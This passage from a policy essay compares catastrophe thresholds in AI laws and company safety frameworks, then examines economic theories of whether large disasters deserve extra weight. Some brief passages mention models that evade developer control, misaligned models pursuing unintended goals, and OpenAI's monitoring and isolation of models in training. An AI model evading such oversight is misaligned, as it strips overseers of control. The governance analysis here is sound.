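California set a much lower floor in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. The Act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature first passed its law, the RAISE Act, with a floor of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought it closer to California's.

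In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for these legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore has two thresholds, one about 40 times the other if "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000.

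Other companies have described the size of a disaster in numbers or words. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. xAI's framework of August 2025 focused on misuse that could foreseeably cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta's framework of February 2025 described catastrophic outcomes in words and listed scenarios that could lead to them. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses "severe risks" that may arise from a model's high-impact capabilities.

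The European Union's AI Act also describes severity in words and sets no threshold for deaths. It defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and safety. The accompanying Code of Practice asks each developer to set its own risk tiers and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

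The table covers the instruments that give a number. The last row is a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in the US Congress.

| Instrument | Severity floor | Likelihood | Stricter treatment above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | no figure | two levels, set by capability |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, one incident | "foreseeable and material" | three tiers, set by capability; scale of harm is one factor in the final judgement |
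| xAI, August 2025 framework | more than 100 deaths or $1 billion | "foreseeable and non-trivial" | none by number of deaths |
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion, one incident | "foreseeable and material" | none by number of deaths |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | same as California | "foreseeable and material", and imminent for a blocking order | none by number of deaths |

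The likelihood column has no numbers. HSE attached a frequency to its figure of 50 deaths, which gave inspectors a point on an F-N graph to draw a line through. The floors for AI have no frequency, so they don't fix a point on the graph. xAI's framework did contain a probability, but it was for the model's behaviour. The company aimed for a model that answered fewer than one in 20 of the requests it was supposed to refuse. A refusal rate is much easier to measure than the chance of a disaster. To work out that chance from the refusal rate, someone would also have to estimate how many people try to cause a disaster and how often an answer helps them succeed.

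### Sixty deaths and sixty million

Suppose releasing one model adds a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people, while releasing another adds the same chance of a pandemic that kills 60 million. Expected deaths are 0.06 a year from the attack and 60,000 a year from the pandemic. Both events exceed California's floor, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not distinguish between them.

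A rule that applies the same likelihood limit to every disaster above 50 deaths is a horizontal line on an F-N graph, with a slope of 0. A neutral line has a slope of 1 and would require the pandemic to be a million times rarer than the attack. Rheinberger and Treich classify a slope below 1 as catastrophe accepting. The rule is therefore even further from the Dutch line than the British line is.

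Suppose the yearly chance of the pandemic were only one in a billion, so that the pandemic and the attack each had 0.06 expected deaths a year. If officials decided that a risk is "material" when its chance is above one in 10,000, the rule would restrict the risk of the attack but not that of the pandemic, which would kill far more people.

Nothing suggests that legislators wanted this result, and the word "material" does not require it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court that read SB 53 similarly could treat a one-in-a-million chance of 60 million deaths as material and a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths as negligible. That would bring the rule closer to neutral, but only through the court's interpretation, because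 the floor itself does not weigh probability and magnitude together.

At the floor, the effect is the reverse. The boilers and the tank from the earlier example have the same expected deaths, but only the tank is above the floor, because it kills everyone at once. In this sense a floor does penalize large accidents, since it gives deaths that happen together extra weight that separate deaths never get. But that extra weight is the same whether an accident kills 51 people or a million.

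The phrase "single incident" adds to this. If a model contributed to a thousand separate incidents with 40 deaths each, 40,000 people would die but no incident would exceed the floor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not limit severe harm to one incident, but its requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also tends to exclude deaths that accumulate slowly.

The floors also count more than deaths. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets SB 53's floor, although it would not appear on an F-N curve. The financial floors have no obvious connection with the number of deaths. Dividing California's $1 billion by its 50 people gives $20 million per person. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the same calculation gives $100 million per person. Both are far above the £1.65 million in HSE's guidance.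 The AI floors look like round numbers for two kinds of very bad event and should not be read as putting a price on life.

### Capability tiers and deaths

Tiers could distinguish between disasters above a minimum size if each tier corresponded to a larger number of deaths. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones.

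In biology, the tiers partly follow the size of the disaster. OpenAI's High tier covers models that can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, with the risk that terrorist attacks become more likely and more frequent. The Critical tier includes models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in US health authorities' most dangerous class. OpenAI says that spreading this ability could cause millions of deaths. A small increase in capability on this scale can therefore bring both a much larger disaster and a much stricter duty.

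However, deaths do not trigger the duty. A model can also reach Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. This condition applies even to a threat that regulators already know and control. A model could therefore reach Critical by removing the need for human labour, without making the worst attack any larger.

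The other two categories are even less closely tied to deaths. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack from a broad instruction. OpenAI says this could lead to catastrophe, but doesn't say how many people might die. In AI self-improvement, one of the two tests for Critical is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The concern is that new capabilities will develop faster than people can oversee them. That doesn't translate directly into a death toll, so it would be hard to place such a capability on an F-N graph.

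The floors and the tiers are only loosely connected in OpenAI's two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lowers the floor from the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths to 50, yet its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons use almost exactly the same wording as the older High and Critical tiers. The top cyber tiers also match, so the lower floor did not change which capabilities trigger action in these areas. Perhaps those capabilities could cause either amount of harm. Even so, the comparison suggests that lowering the number of deaths in an AI rule may not make the rule stricter.

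The size of a disaster can still matter at a later stage, when OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It considers the scale and probability of harm, and expects safeguards to be proportionate to the risk. It also adds safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These rules contain no formula, so OpenAI could demand more where a disaster could be larger, weigh everything by expected deaths, or demand no more at all. OpenAI also prioritizes tests of biological capabilities over chemical ones because biological threats could do more harm.

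OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating is based on the model's abilities and doesn't require an estimate of deaths. OpenAI had already taken expensive precautions in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, when it thought only that Astra might be Critical. Constantin reported then that the company had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It had also required new monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

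OpenAI has since added rules that depend on where a model is used. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers the path from training to public release. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model at work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on software that screens its actions. For public release, OpenAI adds further tests and investigates misuse. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

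These stages limit exposure, much as a planning authority limits the number of people near a plant, because a fault that could reach millions of people through a public model can reach only a few through an isolated one. Some of the duties apply regardless of severity. OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, likewise argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it aspires to full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

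Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to two thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The report uses eight main claims to assess the danger from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Two of the claims state that the expected harm from particular kinds of misalignment is low. Others concern catastrophic harm, for which the report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. It expresses likelihoods in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The language of expected harm is compatible with neutrality. Treating irreversible threats separately could justify more caution about some disasters, but on the grounds of irreversibility rather than the number of deaths.

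AI companies' safety policies commonly use a model's capabilities as the trigger for stricter measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of twelve companies' policies by an organization that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds among their shared components. Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe. Meta would stop development if a model uniquely enabled one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and would withhold a model that gave significant help without making the scenario possible. The tiers in the EU's Code of Practice also rest mainly on capabilities, although developers may add estimates of risk. In all these cases, a higher tier usually means that a disaster is easier to cause, but whether the disaster would also be larger depends on the capability.

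### The dispute over the 50-person figure

The number 50 became controversial in October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting to lawmakers. Under the bill, as described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their frontier models. If they found a catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model's release.

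The judge could issue this blocking order only for a catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property damage, the same floor as in California. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. TechSpot mocked the implication that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would not be a problem.

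Other critics objected to different parts of the bill. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would have to show that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called these two tests an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would make people less safe than no legislation would. Nathan Calvin, Nat Purser and Nate Soares, whom Novara Media describes as AI safety experts, warned that the bill would weaken existing safeguards and limit federal oversight. The bill would also prevent states from enforcing tougher safety laws.

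Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on thresholds came directly from California law. He said the bill would not absolve companies of liability or stop the government from using other tools to protect the public. But he accepted that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds, to make the national standard as strong as possible. A company spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies", which Anthropic had been advocating since June.

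Cimino is right about where the number came from, but the draft uses it differently. In California, the floor identifies risks that companies must manage and disclose, while in the draft it limits when the government may stop a model. A risk to 40 people would fall outside both rules. A company in California would not have to treat that risk as catastrophic, and under the draft the Commerce Department could not get an order blocking the model, however likely the deaths were. According to TechSpot, the draft also prevents any other federal department, agency or office from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The other tools Cimino mentioned would therefore have to work another way, such as through liability after the event.

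A lower floor would answer TechSpot's objection but not Mowshowitz's. If Congress cut the floor from 50 to ten, the government could act against some smaller disasters, but a risk to 60 million people would still have to meet the same tests of imminence and necessity as a risk to 11. A supporter of a disproportionate penalty would want those tests to become easier to meet as the possible death toll rises, for example by letting a judge act on a lower probability or a more distant danger. Neither the published criticism nor Anthropic's reply proposed this.

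### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, comes closer to grading disasters by size. It proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The national standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies to check that safeguards matched each model's level.

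The two models for this scale are the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The highest nuclear category is for facilities where an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, the middle one for consequences across the site, and the lowest for consequences only close to the accident. A facility's category reflects how bad an uncontrolled release would be, and a low probability of release does not by itself lower it. Biosafety levels depend on the organism and the work, including how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

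Such an AI scale would at least separate a model that could help kill 60 people from one that could help kill 60 million. But the proposal doesn't specify death tolls or likelihoods. Its principle that a riskier model needs stronger protection is compatible with both the slope of 1 used by Hong Kong's planners and the slope of 2 used by Dutch reactor regulators. The agencies would have to decide how many levels to put between 60 deaths and 60 million, and how much more costly the safeguards should become at each level.

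## The case against a penalty, from equal weight for each death and from fairness

An agency that had to set those levels could give size no extra weight, so that a disaster with a million times the deaths would count as a million times as bad. One argument for this view is that every death is equally bad, so one event that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 events that kill one person each. A separate argument, from fairness, supports giving large disasters less weight than their expected deaths. A planner who dislikes seeing some people die while others live has a reason to prefer that they share the same fate, whether they all live or all die.

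### Equal weight for each death

Someone killed when the tank of toxic gas fails loses as much as someone killed alone by her boiler. Suppose a planner instead scores each accident by the square of its deaths and tries to keep the total low. Rescuing a person who would have died alone lowers the total by 1. Rescuing one of the thousand residents while the other 999 die lowers it by 1,999, from 1,000,000 to 998,001. This planner would sooner let 1,998 people die in separate accidents than give up that one rescue. A defender of the penalty may answer that the extra weight belongs to the disaster, not to any particular victim. But the disaster is almost as large with 999 deaths as with 1,000, so its size doesn't justify giving that one rescue so much weight.

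In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives this intuition a formal basis. It has three premises:

- Each person's stake in an uncertain policy is their expected utility. Utility is a number for how well the person fares in an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability.
- The planner is consistent in the same way. She gives every final outcome a score and ranks policies by their expected score.
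- The planner follows the Pareto principle. If two policies give everyone the same expected utility, they are equally good. If one policy gives somebody more and nobody less, it is better.

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) restates the conclusion that the planner's score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, possibly plus a constant.

For deaths, the argument is short enough to give in full. Assume also that the planner is impartial, so that her score depends only on how many of the thousand residents die. Call the score V(d) for d deaths. Now compare an accident that is certain to kill a random 100 residents with a one-in-ten chance that all 1,000 die. Each resident has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. V(100) must therefore equal nine tenths of V(0) plus one tenth of V(1,000). The same comparison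 works for any d:

V(d) = (1 − d/1000) × V(0) + (d/1000) × V(1000)

This function is linear. A penalty on large accidents requires a nonlinear function, so anyone who supports such a penalty has to reject a premise.

The Pareto principle is the hardest premise for a supporter of the penalty to give up. The planner who squares deaths gives the tank an expected score of 1 a year. She would replace it with a thousand independent boilers, each with a five in 10,000 chance of killing its owner in a given year, because together they score only about 0.75. Every resident's risk would then be 500 times higher than under the tank, and no resident who cared only about surviving would agree to the exchange. A milder penalty leads to a milder version of the same problem, because a planner who strictly prefers the boilers when individual risks are equal will still prefer them when they are slightly more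 dangerous for everyone.

A utilitarian can be neutral between one large accident and many small ones without counting every death equally. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), the legal scholar Matthew Adler measures the harm of a death by the lifetime well-being the person loses, so protecting the young usually does more good by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian could therefore consider a school fire worse than a care-home fire that kills as many people, and still be indifferent between one large school fire and many small ones with the same total deaths.

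### Cost-benefit analysis and a fixed safety budget

Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it puts the same price on every expected death. Analysts derive this price, the value of a statistical life, from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, the value is $8 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency used roughly that figure when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. At that price, eliminating the tank and eliminating the boilers are each worth $8,000 a year. Rheinberger and Treich add that several widely used economic models of climate change are also neutral, because they rest on a utilitarian sum.

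This result depends on the fixed price. If analysts instead asked people what they would pay to avoid each hazard, people might offer more to avoid a catastrophe, out of horror or because they distrust very small probabilities. That would add a penalty to the analysis, but it would come from the public's wishes rather than the arithmetic.

A penalty changes a decision only by breaking a tie or by overriding a comparison of expected deaths and costs. Suppose a safety authority has £100 million for equipment that will last 50 years. It can improve level crossings, where people die one at a time, and prevent five deaths a year. Or it can strengthen a gas terminal and cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 people from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000.

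| | Level crossings | Gas terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented per year | 5 | 1 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 50 years | 250 | 50 |
| Cost per expected death prevented | £400,000 | £2 million |
| Yearly reduction in expected squared deaths | 5 | 1,000 |

A neutral authority improves the crossings. An authority that squares deaths strengthens the terminal instead, because that scores 200 times better, and it saves 200 fewer people on average. An exponent much lower than 2 also reverses the choice. If the authority raises deaths to the power a, the terminal scores better when 0.001 × 1000ᵃ exceeds 5, which is when a is above about 1.23.

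Spending the money on the terminal is a gamble, which these averages don't show. In roughly 19 out of 20 possible futures, it saves nobody over the 50 years. In the remaining one, it saves 1,000 people, about 750 more than the crossings would have. A supporter of the penalty has to explain why that one future should get more weight than its probability.

Under neutrality, the weight given to a disaster still grows in proportion to its deaths. The severity floors in current AI rules barely distinguish 60 deaths from 60 million, so someone convinced by Harsanyi's argument would still want those rules to respond far more to the size of a disaster.

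### Diamond's three cases

A neutral planner ignores how risks and deaths fall among people. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967 with an example about two people and a coin. Rheinberger and Treich present it as three cases, in which a person who lives has a utility of 1 and a person who dies has a utility of 0:

- Shared fate: both people live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
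- Coin-chosen victim: exactly one person dies, and the coin decides which.
- Fixed victim: the same person dies however the coin lands.

Expected deaths are one in every case. The shared fate is the most catastrophic, because the number of deaths is either zero or two.

Economists compare such cases with a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for a society based on how well each person fares. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility. Prioritarian functions give more weight to people who are worse off by applying a concave function to each person's utility before adding. The calculations below use the square root.

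The ex ante prioritarian function takes the square root of each person's expected utility before the coin lands, then adds the roots. The shared fate and the coin-chosen victim both score √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, while the fixed victim scores √1 + √0 = 1. The ex post prioritarian function takes the square root of each person's final utility, adds the roots within each outcome, and then averages over the coin flip. That gives 1 in all three cases.

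Fleurbaey's function uses the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of utility that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. This level is 1 when both people live and 0 when both die, so the shared fate scores 0.5 on average. When one lives and one dies, the average of the square roots of their utilities is 0.5, and squaring it gives 0.25.

| Function (with square root) | Shared fate | Coin-chosen victim | Fixed victim |
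|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Diamond objected that it is fairer to choose the victim by coin toss than to pick one directly, and only the ex ante prioritarian function reflects this. Fleurbaey answers that if having had a fair chance matters, the utilities should already include it.

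The comparison between the shared fate and the coin-chosen victim is more directly relevant to disasters. A catastrophe-averse planner must prefer the coin-chosen victim, but three of the four functions are neutral and Fleurbaey's ranks the shared fate higher. Other functions give the catastrophe-averse ranking, but economists had to add a further term or curve to get it.

The result does not depend on using zeros and ones. Adler imagines two people, Raj and Sadie, who each have an even chance of surviving. Raj's lifetime well-being is 100 if he survives and 36 if he dies now, and Sadie's is 144 or 64. Adler then varies only how their fates are linked. The utilitarian score is always 172, and both prioritarian scores also stay the same. The equally distributed equivalent averages 85 when they live or die together, 83 when their fates are independent and 81 when exactly one survives.

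Adler defends ex post prioritarianism. A person can therefore care a good deal about the worst off, as he does, and still be indifferent between the boilers and the tank.

### Why a shared fate can seem fairer

A planner using Fleurbaey's function prefers a shared fate because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. Schelling's example of a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective, shows why a shared fate can be appealing. Flying together scores 0.75 on this function, while taking separate aircraft, which always kills one of the four, scores about 0.56.

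Schelling's own reason was bereavement, which a utilitarian can accept without caring about equality. Suppose that losing a relative harms each survivor a tenth as much as dying would. Separate flights then result in one death plus bereavement equal to three tenths of a death, while a shared flight results in one expected death. On this reading, the family avoids a harm that a count of deaths leaves out.

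Dislike of inequality would lead further, to treating the boilers as worse than the tank. In the district of a thousand residents, if a fraction x of them die, Fleurbaey's function with the square root gives (1 − x)², so the loss is 2x − x². One death from a boiler is a loss of about 0.002. The failure of the tank, which kills everyone, is a loss of 1, or 0.001 per death. At equal expected deaths, the boilers are about twice as bad as the tank. A cube root, which expresses a stronger dislike of inequality, would make them about three times as bad. The planner who squares deaths, by contrast, considers the tank about a thousand times worse than the boilers.

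Even this factor of two depends on treating the district as a separate society. If the planner instead counts a national population of 60 million, the tank kills only one person in 60,000, and its deaths count almost exactly as much as those from the boilers. The preference for shared fates is therefore strong in a small closed group but nearly vanishes when most of society survives. It would be strong again for a disaster that threatened most of humanity, where giving deaths less weight because people die together looks least attractive.

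### Keeney's conflict between equal risks and small disasters

Fairness can also mean that nobody should face a much higher risk than others. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) defines equity as a preference for balancing individual risks. He showed that this preference conflicts with aversion to catastrophes, and that any utility function over the number of deaths that expresses it must be risk prone.

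The reason is that equalizing independent risks makes large losses more likely. Suppose one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has a 1/4 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5 per cent. If a policy gives each of them a 3/8 chance, expected deaths stay at 0.75, but the chance that both die rises to about 14.1 per cent. In general, when the risks are p₁ and p₂ and the policy moves δ of risk from the first person to the second, the chance that both die rises by δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ). This is positive for any transfer that narrows the gap without reversing it.

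Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove the result for any number of people whose risks are independent before and after the change. The change always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, in the sense of a mean-preserving spread.

A technical note from 1982, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, reduces the conflict between catastrophe aversion and equity to a choice between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each member. In a group of 100, the independent risks give a 37 per cent chance of no deaths, 37 per cent of one death and 26 per cent of two or more. Someone averse to catastrophes must prefer the certain death, whereas Keeney's equity condition favours the independent risks.

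A planner who expresses equity this way scores only the number of deaths, so she cannot distinguish a victim chosen by lottery from one chosen by name. If she rejects the certain death because it would be unfair to a named person, she must also reject it when a fair lottery picks the victim, although everyone's risk is then equal. Keeney's definition of equity is not the only one. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) analyses six equity conditions for a society of two and works out which are compatible.

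Independence is also least plausible in disasters, because a single flood or gas release threatens many people. Bernard and colleagues therefore drop the assumption. They again start with independent risks of one half and one quarter, and equalize them at three eighths. Depending on how the policy links the two people's fates, the chance that both die can fall from 12.5 per cent to zero, stay the same or rise to 37.5 per cent. Equalizing the risks makes the deaths more catastrophic only if the correlation afterwards exceeds a critical value, about −0.07 in this example. If the policy leaves the correlation unchanged or raises it, Keeney's conflict remains.

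Some technologies can make risks both more equal and more closely linked. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which could narrow the gap in risk between good and bad drivers. A software fault could also make the system fail in every car on the same day.

With three or more people, knowing that each pair of risks is uncorrelated is not enough to tell how equalizing the risks changes the chance that everyone dies. In one of their examples, three people have risks of three quarters, one quarter and one half, and all three die with a probability of one in eight. A policy then equalizes the risks at one half and leaves every pair uncorrelated, but removes any chance that all three die. The variance in the number of deaths still rises, from 0.625 to 0.75, because exactly two people now die three quarters of the time and nobody dies the rest of the time.

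Keeney's conflict can also be very small. Suppose one house in the district has a faulty boiler with a yearly risk of one in 1,000, and the other 999 residents face no risk. Spreading that risk evenly produces the thousand boilers of the original example. Expected deaths stay at 0.001 a year, but the chance of two or more deaths rises from zero to about one in two million. Few people would leave one household to bear the whole risk just to avoid that increase. Whether a common cause links the deaths matters far more than how evenly the risk is spread, since the tank and the boilers give every resident the same risk and differ only in whether the deaths are linked.

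### Objections to neutrality and to shared fates

Fleurbaey calls utilitarianism's indifference to distribution its most disturbing feature. Critics who share this view usually reject Harsanyi's application of the Pareto principle to expected utilities instead of final ones. In Adler's example, one policy tosses a coin to decide which of two people, Lillian and Maya, gets 70 units of well-being and which gets 30. Another gives each of them slightly less than 50, say 49, for certain. Each woman's expected well-being is higher with the coin toss, at 50, so the Pareto principle applied to expected utilities favours it. But a planner who ranks outcomes by adding the square roots of each person's well-being knows that the coin toss will produce a worse outcome however it lands, because √70 + √30 is about 13.8 and √49 + √49 is 14.

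Adler shows that a planner who favours reducing inequality in this way cannot always satisfy both the Pareto principle and dominance, the rule that a policy is better if it is certain to produce a better outcome. Adler and Fleurbaey both keep dominance and give up the full Pareto principle, because someone who knew how the coin would land would see a winner and a loser rather than two people with equal prospects.

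This is a serious objection to Harsanyi's theorem, but it does little to support a penalty on disasters. It justifies overriding people's prospects when the outcome will be unequal, and the tank leaves its thousand residents equal. Fleurbaey thinks that when everyone faces the same fate, the planner should follow their common expected utility. He suggests that avoiding catastrophe above all else may seem attractive only because people worry that a disaster for one generation endangers later ones, but his model already counts everyone relevant, including future generations.

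A preference for shared fates can also conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose the aircraft that could carry Schelling's whole family had a 40 per cent chance of crashing, while separate flights would give each person a 25 per cent risk of death. Flying together would still score higher on Fleurbaey's function, at 0.6 against 0.56, although it would increase everyone's risk. The function does not weight each death equally either. Preventing a single isolated death in the district is worth 1,999 times as much as saving one resident when the other 999 die. For the planner who squares deaths, the ratio is reversed.

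Adler's preferred function avoids that result, but it can rank an option higher even when it gives everyone a lower expected wellbeing and neither option involves inequality. If the function adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing, it ranks a certain 1.1 for everyone above an even chance that everyone gets 4 or everyone gets 0, although the gamble gives each person an expected 2. Fleurbaey considers this kind of paternalism hard to justify.

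Adler's main objection to Fleurbaey's function is that its ranking of policies can depend on how well off unaffected people are. In Adler's example, two policies differ only in their effects on Charles and Deb, but which one scores better depends on how well off a third person, Ernie, is. The unaffected people can include the dead, so a decision about future risks could depend on how well past generations lived. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds that, to exclude the dead within Fleurbaey's approach, the function must be utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form.

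Fleurbaey acknowledges the difficulty and proves a result close to Harsanyi's. Suppose a planner accepts dominance and respects the expected utility of any group whose members all face the same risk, while everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected by the choice. She must then rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. The requirement about groups is a much weaker version of the Pareto principle than Harsanyi's, and Fleurbaey concedes that it is harder to reject.

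Schelling's advice may not apply to a whole community, even if it is right for the family. Most of the people who would grieve for a family member are in the family, so flying together avoids much of the grief if the plane crashes. The residents of a district have friends and relatives elsewhere who would still mourn if the tank killed everyone at once. The family is also choosing for itself, whereas the authority that approves a tank decides for a thousand people. And a family that loses one member can turn to neighbours, doctors and a functioning town, which a large disaster may destroy along with its victims. A neutral planner can count the loss of that support as a further harm, just as Schelling counted grief, without giving any one death more weight than another.

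## The case for giving deaths in large disasters extra weight

Some people think deaths are worse when they come together, even before anyone counts the damage a disaster does to the survivors and their institutions. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published in 2007. It has three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths:

- The remote disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, and otherwise kills nobody.
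- The coin toss has an even chance of killing 400 people or nobody.
- The certain loss kills exactly 200 people.

Sunstein would give the remote disaster priority because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200. He therefore wants cost-benefit analysis to give catastrophic losses extra weight. He also worries that governments might put the remote disaster last, because people often neglect harms that are very large but very unlikely.

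The remote disaster is an imperfect test of whether bunching is bad in itself, because a country that lost two-thirds of its people would probably also lose its hospitals, food supply and government, and a neutral planner can count those losses separately. Comparing the coin toss with the certain loss is a better test, since the United States would keep functioning after 400 deaths just as it would after 200. Someone who thinks bunching is bad in itself should still consider the coin toss worse. Many people who feel sure about the remote disaster may have no firm view about the coin toss and the certain loss, which would suggest that social collapse explains much of their reaction to the disaster.

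### Making each further death count for more

The simplest way to penalize concentrating deaths in one event is to score an event with N deaths as Nᵃ, where a is greater than 1, and then average the scores by probability. If a is 2, 200 certain deaths score 40,000, a 50% chance of 400 deaths scores 80,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths scores 40 billion. The last counts as a million times as bad as the first. A planner using this rule would let almost 200,000 people die for certain to remove that one-in-a-million chance.

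A milder exponent gives less extreme results. If a is 1.1, the remote disaster is as bad as about 700 certain deaths and the coin toss is as bad as 213. But any exponent above 1 implies that each death in an event is worse than the one before. With an exponent of 2, the last death in the remote disaster counts about 400 million times as much as an isolated death, and with 1.1, about seven times as much. A factor of seven is easier to defend, but the last victim still loses no more than anyone else.

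Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a different function. In Rheinberger and Treich's version, the planner scores each outcome as

(1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…(1 − εuₙ)) / ε

and then averages over the possible outcomes. Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people in the society, and ε is a constant that sets the attitude to catastrophe. The function is averse if ε is positive and accepting if ε is negative. In Diamond's example of two people and a coin, the shared fate scores 1 − ε/2, while the coin-chosen victim and the fixed victim each score 1. With a positive ε, the planner would rather be certain that one person dies than risk losing both.

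If survivors have a utility of 1 and the dead have a utility of 0, each further death counts 1/(1 − ε) times as much as the one before, so the weights grow exponentially. With an ε of one in 100 million, Sunstein's remote disaster is as bad as about 640 certain deaths, and the coin toss is almost exactly as bad as the certain loss. This fits the intuition that deaths deserve extra weight when most of a country dies, but not when 400 people die rather than 200. But if ε is one in 10 million, the remote disaster is as bad as about 62 million certain deaths. The result depends almost entirely on ε, and few people could say which value matches their own view.

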